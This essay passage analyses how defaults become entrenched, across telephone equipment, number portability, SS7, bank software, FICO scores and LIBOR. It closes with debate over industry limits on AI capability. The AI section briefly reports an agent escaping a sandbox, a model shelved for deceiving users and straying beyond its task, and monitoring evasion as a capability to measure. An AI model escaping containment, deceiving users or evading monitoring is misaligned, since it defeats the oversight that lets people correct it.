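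Litton left the market a few months later and sued. AT&T replied that it had tried in good faith to protect the network, and that antitrust law made it risky for AT&T to set and enforce standards for its competitors. AT&T also blamed Litton's failure on weak products and a bribery scandal. The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and awarded Litton about $92 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. The Second Circuit upheld the award.

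### Who gained from the equipment rules

In late 1975 the FCC approved a registration programme to replace the device. Once a manufacturer showed that a model met technical limits, customers could plug it in directly. New models from AT&T had to meet the same limits. The FCC extended the programme to office systems in 1976, and the last court challenge failed in October 1977, more than nine years after the Carterfone decision.

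While the restrictions lasted, AT&T kept customers it might otherwise have lost, but it did not necessarily keep all of the gain. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit case that upheld registration, state regulators said they let telephone companies charge more than cost for office equipment and extension telephones, and that the surplus held down charges for households with a single telephone. On this account, businesses paid for the lock-in and households received part of the gain.

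An association of state regulators estimated that open competition would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. That is about $4.50 to $9.25 for each of the roughly 80 million American households. Two of the three judges were unconvinced, noting that the companies could not show any loss of equipment sales since 1969, when customers first gained the right to attach their own. States could also continue the subsidy by charging businesses more for their lines, which had no competition. In dissent, Judge Widener replied that sales had held up because few people would buy a telephone if they also had to rent a device to connect it. If he was right, the device had been protecting AT&T's revenue, whether or not it also protected the network.

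Equipment prices fell in the 1980s, after further deregulation and the break-up of AT&T, and local telephone companies raised other charges to make up for lost income. Office customers gained most clearly, while some households probably paid more. *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (Olley and Pakes, 1996) found that productivity in equipment manufacturing grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to more productive plants. Registration was only one of the changes in that period, so these gains cannot all be attributed to it.

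### Keeping a telephone number

Telephone numbers tied customers to a company in a different way. From 1986, the three digits after 800 in an American toll-free number identified the long-distance company that carried the call. A mail-order firm that had printed its number in every catalogue had to change that number to switch from AT&T to its rival MCI. The FCC removed this obstacle on 1 May 1993.

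In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard measured the effect of portability on prices using 219 contracts that AT&T offered to large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free calls. Others covered only services that customers could already move freely, so they served as a control group. After portability, prices in the control group did not change significantly, while average call prices across all the contracts fell by 4.4%. Toll-free calls made up 31% of the average contract, so this implies that toll-free prices fell by about 14%. Prices for toll-free service that AT&T and MCI sold separately fell by about the same amount.

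Large customers gained most from number portability. AT&T's margin fell about 12% more on its largest contract than on its smallest. Prices started to fall after the FCC announced portability but before it took effect in May 1993, which suggests that customers were looking ahead. Portability alone would have done little for a customer with years left on a contract, so the FCC also let many large customers cancel their contracts when it took effect. AT&T renegotiated many of those contracts in advance.

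The technology for portability had been available since 1987, but a court ruling that it belonged to AT&T delayed portability by six years. A business that spent $3 million a year on toll-free calls would have saved about $420,000 a year at the lower price. If the saving would have been the same in each of those six years, the delay cost that business about $2.5 million.

Mobile customers also gained unequally when they won the right to keep their numbers. Minjung Park's *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) gives these average price reductions for American plans. The last column is calculated from the other two.

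| Type of plan | Monthly reduction | Percentage | Implied earlier price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest minutes | $0.19 | 0.97% | $20 |
| Medium | $3.64 | 4.84% | $75 |
| Most minutes | $10.29 | 6.81% | $151 |

The effect on the lightest users was close to zero. An earlier draft, also called *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, suggests that mobile companies had been charging more to groups with high switching costs. Heavy users probably had more people to tell about a new number, and the companies could price those users' plans separately.

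A right to keep one's number when switching phone companies does not guarantee lower prices. Lyons (2018) compared countries over time and found that the effect on average mobile prices depended on how the switching process worked. Number portability can also raise some prices. Without it, callers could recognise the numbers of a company that was more expensive to call and avoid the extra charge. Once numbers can move between companies, callers no longer know which company they are calling, so that company has less reason to keep the charge low.

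### A signalling system that nobody replaces

Toll-free portability relied on a newer technology, Signalling System 7 (SS7), which telephone networks use to route calls. SS7 later became a default that is hard to replace. Engineers designed it in the 1970s, when only a few large telephone companies had access and could reasonably trust one another. A network using SS7 therefore tends to act on a message without proof that the sender is authorized. Many more companies now have access, and some resell it. An intruder with access can sometimes locate a mobile phone or divert its text messages, including security codes from banks.

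An operator that replaced SS7 on its own would gain little. Its customers would still want to call people on other networks and use their phones abroad, so it would have to keep accepting SS7 messages, and intruders could keep sending them.

Operators may lose money even if they all replace the system together. Suppose ten operators each have customers who will suffer $30 million of harm from forged messages over the next ten years. Each operator bears $3 million of this in refunds and complaints, and its customers and their banks bear the rest. Replacing the system would cost each operator $12 million. If all ten did so and the harm stopped, society would avoid $300 million of harm at a cost of $120 million, but every operator would be $9 million worse off.

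Farrell and Saloner found that firms that want the same change can escape an old standard by talking to each other. Talking would not help these ten, because none of them wants the change. If the law made operators pay for the whole $30 million, each would gain $18 million from moving together, and they would only have to agree on a date. In practice, operators can filter out suspicious messages, which costs less and helps their own customers immediately. But filters miss some attacks, and improving them makes replacement less urgent.

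Nobody owns SS7 the way AT&T owned its network, so no company can charge users extra for being tied to it. The operators gain only by avoiding the expense of replacing it. Protocols that let AI agents from different companies exchange instructions could develop the same problem if they spread first among a few trusted firms and later open to everyone.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Google's objection to opening Android to rival assistants resembles AT&T's case for its device. Both companies pointed to a real danger and concluded that they had to control access. AT&T's record is a good reason to ask whether a published standard would deal with the danger equally well. However, while a laboratory can measure whether a telephone's signal is too strong, nobody has an equally reliable way to certify that an assistant with access to someone's email will never misuse it. Registration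 would therefore probably protect people less well on a smartphone than it did on the telephone network.

AT&T's customers also had no other network to join, whereas an AI buyer can choose among several leading vendors. An AI vendor that banned outside tools would lose some customers to those that allowed them, which should limit how long it could maintain a restriction like AT&T's. But no regulator passes an AI vendor's profits on to households, as state regulators could with some of AT&T's equipment profits.

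The price effects of number portability are also an uncertain guide to AI. AT&T had to charge similar toll-free customers the same price whether they were new or not, so it could not compete for new customers with early discounts, as AI vendors can. A prompt may also work differently on another model, whereas a telephone number works the same way on any network. Even if portability rules for AI eliminated the $100,000 that the insurer would spend rewriting prompts and connections, the other $150,000 of its switching cost would remain.

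AI vendors can also withdraw the product. A customer who bought a registered telephone in 1978 could keep using it as long as it met the standards, and AT&T could not shut down the network it plugged into. Even a buyer with the right to attach any tool to a model and export every prompt would have to repeat its tests when the vendor retired that model.

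## Who gained from old systems in banking and credit

AI buyers have to repeat their tests whenever a vendor retires a model, but banks more often depend on software and formulas that stay in use, some for decades. The cost of these old systems often falls on people who didn't choose them.

### Core banking software

A bank's core system tracks accounts, processes deposits, withdrawals and loans, and does the bank's bookkeeping. Most American banks get theirs from an outside supplier. According to the Kansas City Fed's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers*, three companies served 72% of the banks in a 2022 survey: Fiserv (42%), Jack Henry (21%) and FIS (9%).

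Banks rarely leave their suppliers. In the same survey, 61% had been with theirs for more than ten years and another 20% for five to ten. Yet 46% of the three companies' customers were dissatisfied, compared with 27% of smaller suppliers' customers. They complained about slow support, poor data maintenance and difficulty connecting other companies' products. Many also objected to the fees for these connections and for upgrades. PYMNTS's *Community Banks Voice Frustration With Core Tech Providers* reports that some executives at small banks feel their banks are turning into franchises of their suppliers.

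Banks can struggle to find out what leaving a supplier would cost. Contracts run to hundreds of pages, and it may be difficult to work out even how long they last. The charge for leaving early, known as a deconversion fee, is often unclear. If a bank does not know the fee when it signs, it cannot favour a supplier that charges less, so suppliers have little reason to compete on it. Some contracts also give the supplier ownership of every modification, so a bank may pay for an improvement that it cannot take elsewhere.

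The suppliers benefit from keeping customers for a long time, though those customers are often unhappy. The Kansas City Fed considers it difficult to tell whether the suppliers exploit this. The dissatisfaction may partly reflect the needs of big banks. Nearly 80% of banks with more than $5 billion in assets were dissatisfied or neutral, compared with about 40% of those with less than $500 million.

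Banks have had some success bargaining together. In 2016, banking and legal executives formed a coalition to negotiate with the suppliers, and in 2020 FIS began offering some small banks a flat monthly price with no minimum term and clearly defined exit fees. Competition from newcomers is less certain, since Fiserv bought one of the most prominent, Finxact, in 2022.

### Old code and IBM's shares

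Many bank systems still use COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that runs mostly on IBM mainframes. These systems are reliable, and replacing them is risky because the code may be the only complete record of the bank's rules. An account opened under a 1985 promotion might still earn interest by its own formula, which a programmer wrote before retiring. If the bank misses that formula, it will get the customer's balance wrong. Even a bank that copies all its data correctly can lose its online service, as TSB did.

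Suppose an old system costs a bank an extra $5 million a year, and replacing it would cost $50 million. A bank that looks only five years ahead expects replacement to save $25 million, so it keeps the old system. It could repeat this calculation every year and spend an extra $100 million over twenty years. That money goes to the companies that supply and maintain the old system.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that its programming tool, Claude Code, could automate much of the work of finding out what old COBOL code does. It said this work takes up most of the effort of modernising a system, and that teams could now modernise one in "quarters instead of years". IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their biggest one-day drop since 18 October 2000, according to Daily Sabah's *IBM shares slump most since 2000 amid Anthropic AI tool shock* (2026). *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts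 COBOL Modernization* (Vlastelica, 2026) puts the decline for February at 27%, so the shares must have lost about 16% that month before the announcement.

The fall shows that investors feared for IBM's income, but it doesn't show what a conversion costs. Anthropic was also promoting its own product. Heise's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems* calls the size of the sell-off surprising and notes that people still have to supervise the work. If analysis accounts for 60% of the $50 million in the example, a tool that did all of it for free would reduce the cost to $20 million, which would cover writing, testing and moving to the new system. The change would then be worthwhile, since the bank expects to save $25 million.

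A bank that rents its core system may gain less, because its supplier owns the code. The supplier could use AI to convert the code and keep the savings.

### How a credit score became the default

The FICO score is probably the closest historical match to an entrenched AI model, since it is also a predictive model. Fair Isaac, the company usually called FICO, designed it to estimate how likely people are to repay, based on their credit histories. Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) hold those histories, and a mortgage lender normally buys a report and a score from each.

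American lenders sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that turn them into bonds. Both have relied on the Classic FICO credit score since the late 1990s, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). They look up the borrower's score in a table to decide how much to charge for the risk. Until recently, a lender could not substitute another company's score and still sell them the loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac therefore chose the score that lenders and borrowers had to pay for.

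Years of use also gave Classic FICO an advantage that a better formula could not quickly match. Bond investors knew how often past borrowers with a score of 700 had fallen behind on payments, and a new model's 700 might mean something different. Even FICO has struggled to replace Classic FICO with its newer model, FICO Score 10T, which examines two years of a borrower's behaviour instead of a single snapshot. According to Fannie Mae, FICO agreed in December 2025 to publish historical 10T scores, which would let investors compare them with what borrowers later did. But Sinnock (2026) reports in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not put 10T into use by late September 2026.

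The imaginary insurer could end up in a similar position if the reinsurer that shares its losses accepted claim assessments from only one AI model, because the reinsurer had used that model's past assessments to set its own premiums. Even if the insurer made all its prompts portable, it would still be unable to switch models.

### The price of a score

The table shows what FICO has charged for mortgage scores. The prices up to 2025 come from HousingWire's *It's official*, and those for 2026 come from Ehsan's *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (2026). The last column gives the price of three scores, one for each bureau.

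| Year | Price per score | Three scores for one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50–$0.60 | $1.50–$1.80 |
| 2023 | $0.60–$2.75 | $1.80–$8.25 |
| 2024 | $3.50 | $10.50 |
| 2025 | $4.95 | $14.85 |
| 2026, first option | $10 | $30 |
| 2026, second option | $4.95, plus $33 if the loan goes ahead | $14.85, plus $99 |

The $99 matches the fee per homebuyer that TransUnion (2025) criticised. On these figures, the second option is cheaper for a lender only if fewer than about 15% of the applicants it scores get a loan.

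FICO was the default for about twenty years before these price increases. In *Credit Score Costs Jump; Lenders Point to Lack of Competition*, Hollier (2024) reports that FICO's chief executive, Will Lansing, said the company was "catching up from 30 years of frozen pricing". A low price is therefore weak evidence that customers could leave, because a supplier may have the power to raise its price long before it does so.

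FICO defended the 2025 price as a small part of the bill. It was about 15% of a package of reports and scores that cost from $80 to well over $100, and about 0.2% of average closing costs of $6,000. FICO blamed the bureaus and resellers for the rest of the package price. Bob Broeksmit, head of the Mortgage Bankers Association, replied that the government required lenders to buy the scores, and that lenders absorbed the cost when an applicant did not complete a loan. The score's small share of the bill also helps explain how FICO could raise the price so far. Hardly anyone would give up a mortgage over $30, and a lender that refused to pay would lose its access to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

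In the three months to September 2026, FICO's revenue from mortgage scores rose 72% from a year earlier, even though volumes fell by a high single-digit percentage. It therefore earned nearly 90% more per score.

### Admitting a rival score

The bureaus together created a rival model, VantageScore. The Credit Score Competition Act of 2018 told the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to set up a process for approving additional scores, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models* (2026). The agency later planned to require lenders to use both VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T from October 2025, but suspended the plan in January 2025. Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025) reports that a Fannie Mae spokesperson said more time would allow "a thoughtful and well-executed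 implementation".

The agency's new director, Bill Pulte, announced in July 2025 that lenders could choose VantageScore immediately. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not start accepting it until 22 April 2026, and then only from approved lenders. Pulte opened VantageScore to all lenders on 4 September. The price of a FICO score rose about eighteenfold in the eight years it took to carry out the law.

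TransUnion has promised to keep VantageScore at $0.99 until the end of 2028, which would save $27 on three scores. But changing the scoring model can affect a borrower far more. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) describes borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Lenders used to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the charge for risk, but since 1 October they have used the same table for both scores without that adjustment. Rocket Mortgage says borrowers who saved money with VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing.

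If VantageScore rates these borrowers correctly, they had been paying too much, but if it overrates them, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now collect too little for the risk. FICO's *Industry Concerns* collects articles warning that letting lenders choose a score endangers mortgage investors. That danger could exist even if both scores were equally accurate. Suppose each score is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, independently of the other. A lender that always uses the same score will be right on average. A lender that submits the higher of the two will be 20 points too high in three cases out of four, so its borrowers will look 10 points safer on average than they are.

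FICO and the credit bureaus both have money at stake. Equifax (2025) accused FICO of "monopoly pricing power", but Equifax co-owns the rival score and sells the credit reports that both models need. Brokers said in January 2026 that a set of three reports cost more than $200, so most of the bill would remain even if the scores were free. Pulte is considering whether to require only two reports. The bureaus' trade association says that all three are critical to the safety of the mortgage industry.

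By September 2026, 37% of new conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore. *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the three largest lenders now offer it. But an application can include both a VantageScore and a FICO score, and Pennymac requires both for some loans. A lender that buys both pays $10.99 per bureau instead of $10 for the FICO score alone, so FICO loses nothing. That fits Lansing's statement that FICO has seen no significant loss of volume.

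Investors expect the competition to hurt FICO eventually. Its shares fell 27% the day after the FHFA announced the shared table, and in October FICO said it would cut about 15% of its workforce. It is holding its $10 price through 2027 for lenders that join a new programme. It has also begun setting mortgage prices customer by customer and will not say whether the average is rising or falling. This could let FICO match a rival's offer to lenders that are ready to leave while charging other lenders more.

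### Replacing LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of the rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow from one another. A company might pay LIBOR plus 2 percentage points on a loan, so its interest rose and fell with the market. Bankers first used it in 1969 to price an $80 million loan for the Shah of Iran. At one time an estimated $400 trillion of contracts referred to it, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). That figure counts the sums used to calculate interest, which in most derivatives never change hands.

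LIBOR was convenient partly because everyone else used it. A bank with a LIBOR loan could easily buy a LIBOR derivative to protect itself against rate changes. But by then banks made few of the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure, so their estimates of the rate relied heavily on judgement, and some banks manipulated them for profit. Banks paid about $9 billion in fines, according to *The $350 trillion problem*. The customers and investors on the other side of their contracts had borne the losses.

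American regulators warned in 2013 that LIBOR was unsound, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC) to find a replacement for the dollar version. The committee chose SOFR, a rate based on about $1 trillion a day of overnight loans secured by US government bonds. Most users kept using LIBOR. ARRC (2023) credits a July 2017 speech by Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, with changing their minds. Bailey said regulators had been working hard to persuade banks to keep submitting the estimates used to set LIBOR. The banks had agreed to continue until the end of 2021, and he would not guarantee LIBOR after that.

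A deadline alone was not enough. More than a year after the speech, borrowers had issued only seven or eight bonds using SOFR. Existing contracts were a bigger problem, because most had a fallback for a few days without LIBOR but no workable one for its permanent end. Many business loans would have switched to a much higher rate. Many bonds would have kept paying the last published rate until they matured, which could have helped or hurt investors depending on where rates went.

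Amending such a bond generally required every investor's consent. If a bond had 100 investors and each was 99% likely to agree, the chance that all would agree was 37%. Some investors also had a reason to refuse, since the faulty clause might benefit them.

The organisers found ways around this for different kinds of contract. In October 2020, the derivatives industry's trade association published a standard amendment that automatically updated the contracts between any two firms that had both signed it. If 1,000 firms all traded with one another, they would need 1,000 signatures instead of 499,500 separate negotiations. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, could convert contracts in bulk. Jones and McCrank (2021) report that the clearing house LCH planned to convert 200,000 sterling contracts worth $20 trillion in one weekend, after converting about $6 trillion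 of contracts in other currencies without disruption.

Congress passed a law in March 2022 to deal with contracts that nobody could amend. The Federal Reserve (2022) then named SOFR-based rates to replace LIBOR in contracts without a workable fallback. Regulators also gave people more time by letting dollar LIBOR continue for existing contracts until June 2023. The last users had a temporary substitute, calculated from the new rates plus a fixed margin, and its final version ended on 30 September 2024.

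### What the change cost, and who paid

The consultancy Oliver Wyman estimated that banks had spent about $10 billion preparing to move away from LIBOR by the end of 2021. That is about $38 for every $1 million of the $265 trillion in contracts that used LIBOR at the start of that year. American Banker's *Libor exit to cost global banks $100 million each this year* (2021) reports that the largest global banks budgeted about $100 million each for 2021 alone. Firms expected to spend a third of their budgets on technology and about a quarter on rewriting contracts.

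Borrowers bore some of the cost. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *LIBOR Discontinuation and the Cost of Bank Loans*, compared American business loans before and after Bailey's speech. Banks that had relied heavily on LIBOR raised the margin on their loans by about 0.23 percentage points relative to other banks, or $23,000 a year on a $10 million loan. The increase was smaller where more lenders competed. Loans that named another benchmark alongside LIBOR showed no significant increase, which suggests that a backup was valuable even before anyone had to use it. The data end in 2019, so they don't show whether borrowers kept paying more after the change was complete.

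ARRC concludes that workable fallback clauses would have made much of this effort unnecessary, and it now advises firms to name a replacement for SOFR in advance. The insurer's compliance approval, which names a single AI model, has the same weakness as those old contracts. The insurer could fix it by testing and approving a second model before it needs one.

The change also gave part of the system a new owner. Many business borrowers wanted to know their interest rate at the start of each period, which is not possible with an overnight rate. The exchange company CME Group therefore publishes and licenses a forward-looking version called Term SOFR. ARRC recommended limiting its use, mainly to business loans, and CME wrote those limits into its licence. The limits were meant to keep Term SOFR from outgrowing the market CME uses to calculate it, but they also reduce the number of contracts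 that depend on one company's licence.

LIBOR was easier to replace than FICO's score partly because the banks that supplied it wanted to stop. FICO earned more from its mortgage scores as the price rose, so it profited from a delay in replacing them. Core banking suppliers also want to keep their customers. Those customers' contracts end on different dates, so they have no common deadline that would make them plan a move together.

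In both LIBOR and mortgage lending, users could make a change together that was too costly for any of them to make alone. At 2026 prices, a lender that buys three scores for each of 100,000 applicants a year pays $3 million for FICO scores and would pay $297,000 for VantageScores. It could not have saved the difference while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only FICO, so at those prices each year of waiting for them to change would have cost it about $2.7 million.

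## How to tell a sound stability argument from a self-serving one

A stability argument is a claim that a default should stay because changing it would cause disruption or harm. Good and bad ones are hard to tell apart during the dispute. A Fannie Mae spokesperson asked for more time to bring in a second credit score, and lenders went on paying for the first. AT&T said the Carterfone would endanger the telephone network but could not explain how. Yet anyone who had told TSB's board to wait would have been right.

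### What the argument has to show

A stability argument is sound only if the change would cause harm, the harm would exceed the benefit, and nobody has a safer way to make the change.

One test of a claim that the change would cause harm is whether anyone has measured that harm. The measurement has to compare the change with the existing default, which does some harm too. A phone maker that expects outside assistants to leak users' email should show how often they do so where they already have access, and how often its own assistant does. If the harm has not happened yet, near misses and controlled tests are the best substitutes.

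Weighing harm against benefit requires counting everyone who is harmed or helped, including people who have no contract with anyone involved. What people lose by waiting is easy to leave out because nobody receives a bill for it. A company that opposes a change usually knows its own losses well but has only a rough idea of anyone else's.

The remaining premise, that the change must be made for everyone at once, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a change has an 80% chance of working, and each of a million users would gain $10 if it worked and lose $60 if it failed. Making the change for everyone at once would lose $4 million on average, so if that were the only option, keeping the default would be better. But the vendor could start with 50,000 users. That trial would lose $200,000 on average, but if the change worked, extending it to the other 950,000 users would gain them $9.5 million.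 With an 80% chance of that gain, users would come out $7.4 million ahead on average.

Certification can serve the same purpose by testing a product before anyone relies on it. A trial helps only if failures show up quickly and stay among the people taking part. A clumsy update to an office assistant meets that condition, but a model that might escape from its developer's test computer does not.

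Another test is whether the speaker accepts the same limit on its own changes. Anthropic has retired models with about 60 days' notice, and OpenAI gave three months for one of its models. If a vendor gave such short notice and then told a regulator that its customers needed two years to adjust to a new rule, it would have to explain the difference. The difference might be justified, since moving to the same vendor's next model is often easy. But if 60 days is too short for the insurer to repeat its tests, the vendor is imposing on buyers the kind of disruption it wants to avoid, while the insurer cannot remove a caution that the vendor trained into the model. A vendor that fails this test does not follow its own principle, though the principle may still be right.

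### Why self-interest does not refute an argument

The company that benefits from a default often knows the most about it, so ignoring everyone with a stake would leave few informed speakers. But there are good reasons to be suspicious of them. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. He also found that American states in the early 1930s tended to set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and had less to fear from road transport.

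Stigler's theory helps predict who will ask for a rule and what form it will take, but not whether the rule is good. Railways stood to gain from weight limits on trucks, but that had no effect on how much damage heavy trucks did to roads or how much weight a bridge could carry.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described a common alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Laws that close liquor shops on Sundays please Baptists, who object to drinking, and bootleggers, who have no legal competition that day. The Baptists make the moral case in public while the bootleggers profit. The moral case for a law is not shown to be wrong just because some of the law's supporters profit from it.

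When a rule has both principled and self-interested supporters, that is a reason to look closely at its details, because the self-interested ones may have influenced them. Ackerman and Hassler describe an expensive example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal both supported American rules that made new power stations clean their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let the power stations buy cleaner coal instead.

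A stake in the outcome makes a speaker's words weaker evidence. Suppose a company would warn of a danger 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not, because the warning is profitable either way. A listener who initially put the chance of danger at 50% should raise it to only 51% after hearing the warning. Actions that cost the company money are stronger evidence. If the company would shelve a finished product 60% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it was not, seeing it do so should raise the same listener's estimate from 50% to 86%.

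### Limits on how capable AI may become

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026). They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

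Some of the harm is already visible. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The claim that no safer method exists is also stronger here than in most disputes, because a trial with a few users may not contain the damage and the proposal already allows gradual, conditional change.

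The weakest premise is that the harm of going further exceeds the benefit. To judge this, people would need to know how much danger each step adds, and perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggests, is a poor guide to that. A lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a large body of writing. The model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

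Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected that loss does not measure anything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and receives feedback. The table uses Anthropic's scores for overall ability from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply.

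| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan says a company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods.

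Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add ability after all training, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions are harder to measure than loss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

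Leading companies could gain from a joint slowdown even if the danger were imaginary. If two companies each spend an extra $10 billion a year on training only because the other does, agreeing to stop would save each of them $10 billion a year, whether or not the models they would have trained were dangerous. We therefore can't tell from the saving whether the agreement protects the public or only the companies.

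Four subscribers to AI services made a similar complaint when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies formed an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September. That day, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The subscribers say a slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for. Their lawyer accepts that AI "could kill us all" but does not want competing companies to set the limits privately.

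The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. But senior employees of several AI companies said in July that they faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If that pressure is decisive, no company will slow down on its own. OpenAI's September pause suggests that a company can stop alone, though perhaps not for long.

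Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between the companies or give them a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the waiver request a ruse and argue for structuring the talks differently. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In a related newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei is not worried enough to delay that sale. Karpf also says that bank inspectors, to whom Amodei compares outside evaluators, matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

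However, there is evidence that safety standards put these companies at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI says its pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does this but says that at other times it does not.

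These actions are better evidence than speeches, but they have other explanations too. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, because customers would not have liked a model that deceived them or strayed beyond its task. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. When Altman raised a joint pause with employees, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Training less would have freed some computing power for customers.

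On consistency, both companies have published their loss figures, but that is much easier than accepting a limit. Amodei's second essay proposes a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally. A better test of consistency will come when a limit stops a company from releasing something its competitors are about to sell.

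A full accounting would weigh subscribers' losses against everyone's safety. If a six-month slowdown cost 100 million subscribers $5 a month each, the total would be $3 billion. The slowdown would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. Nobody outside the companies can estimate that reduction well, and even insiders disagree about the evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. Withholding such information is a sensible precaution for a company that wants slower progress, and it also protects trade secrets.

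Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives some figures on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The most important missing evidence is how often serious incidents occur at each level of capability, with comparable figures from every leading company. It would also help to know where the first limit would fall, because a limit just above one company's best model and just below a competitor's planned one would greatly benefit the first company.

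### Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models with downloadable weights. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. Companies like these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

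Most stability arguments defend an existing default, but the chairs want to stop a new one from forming because they expect it to be hard to remove. This is a reasonable response to Collingridge's dilemma if the models are dangerous and would take years to replace.

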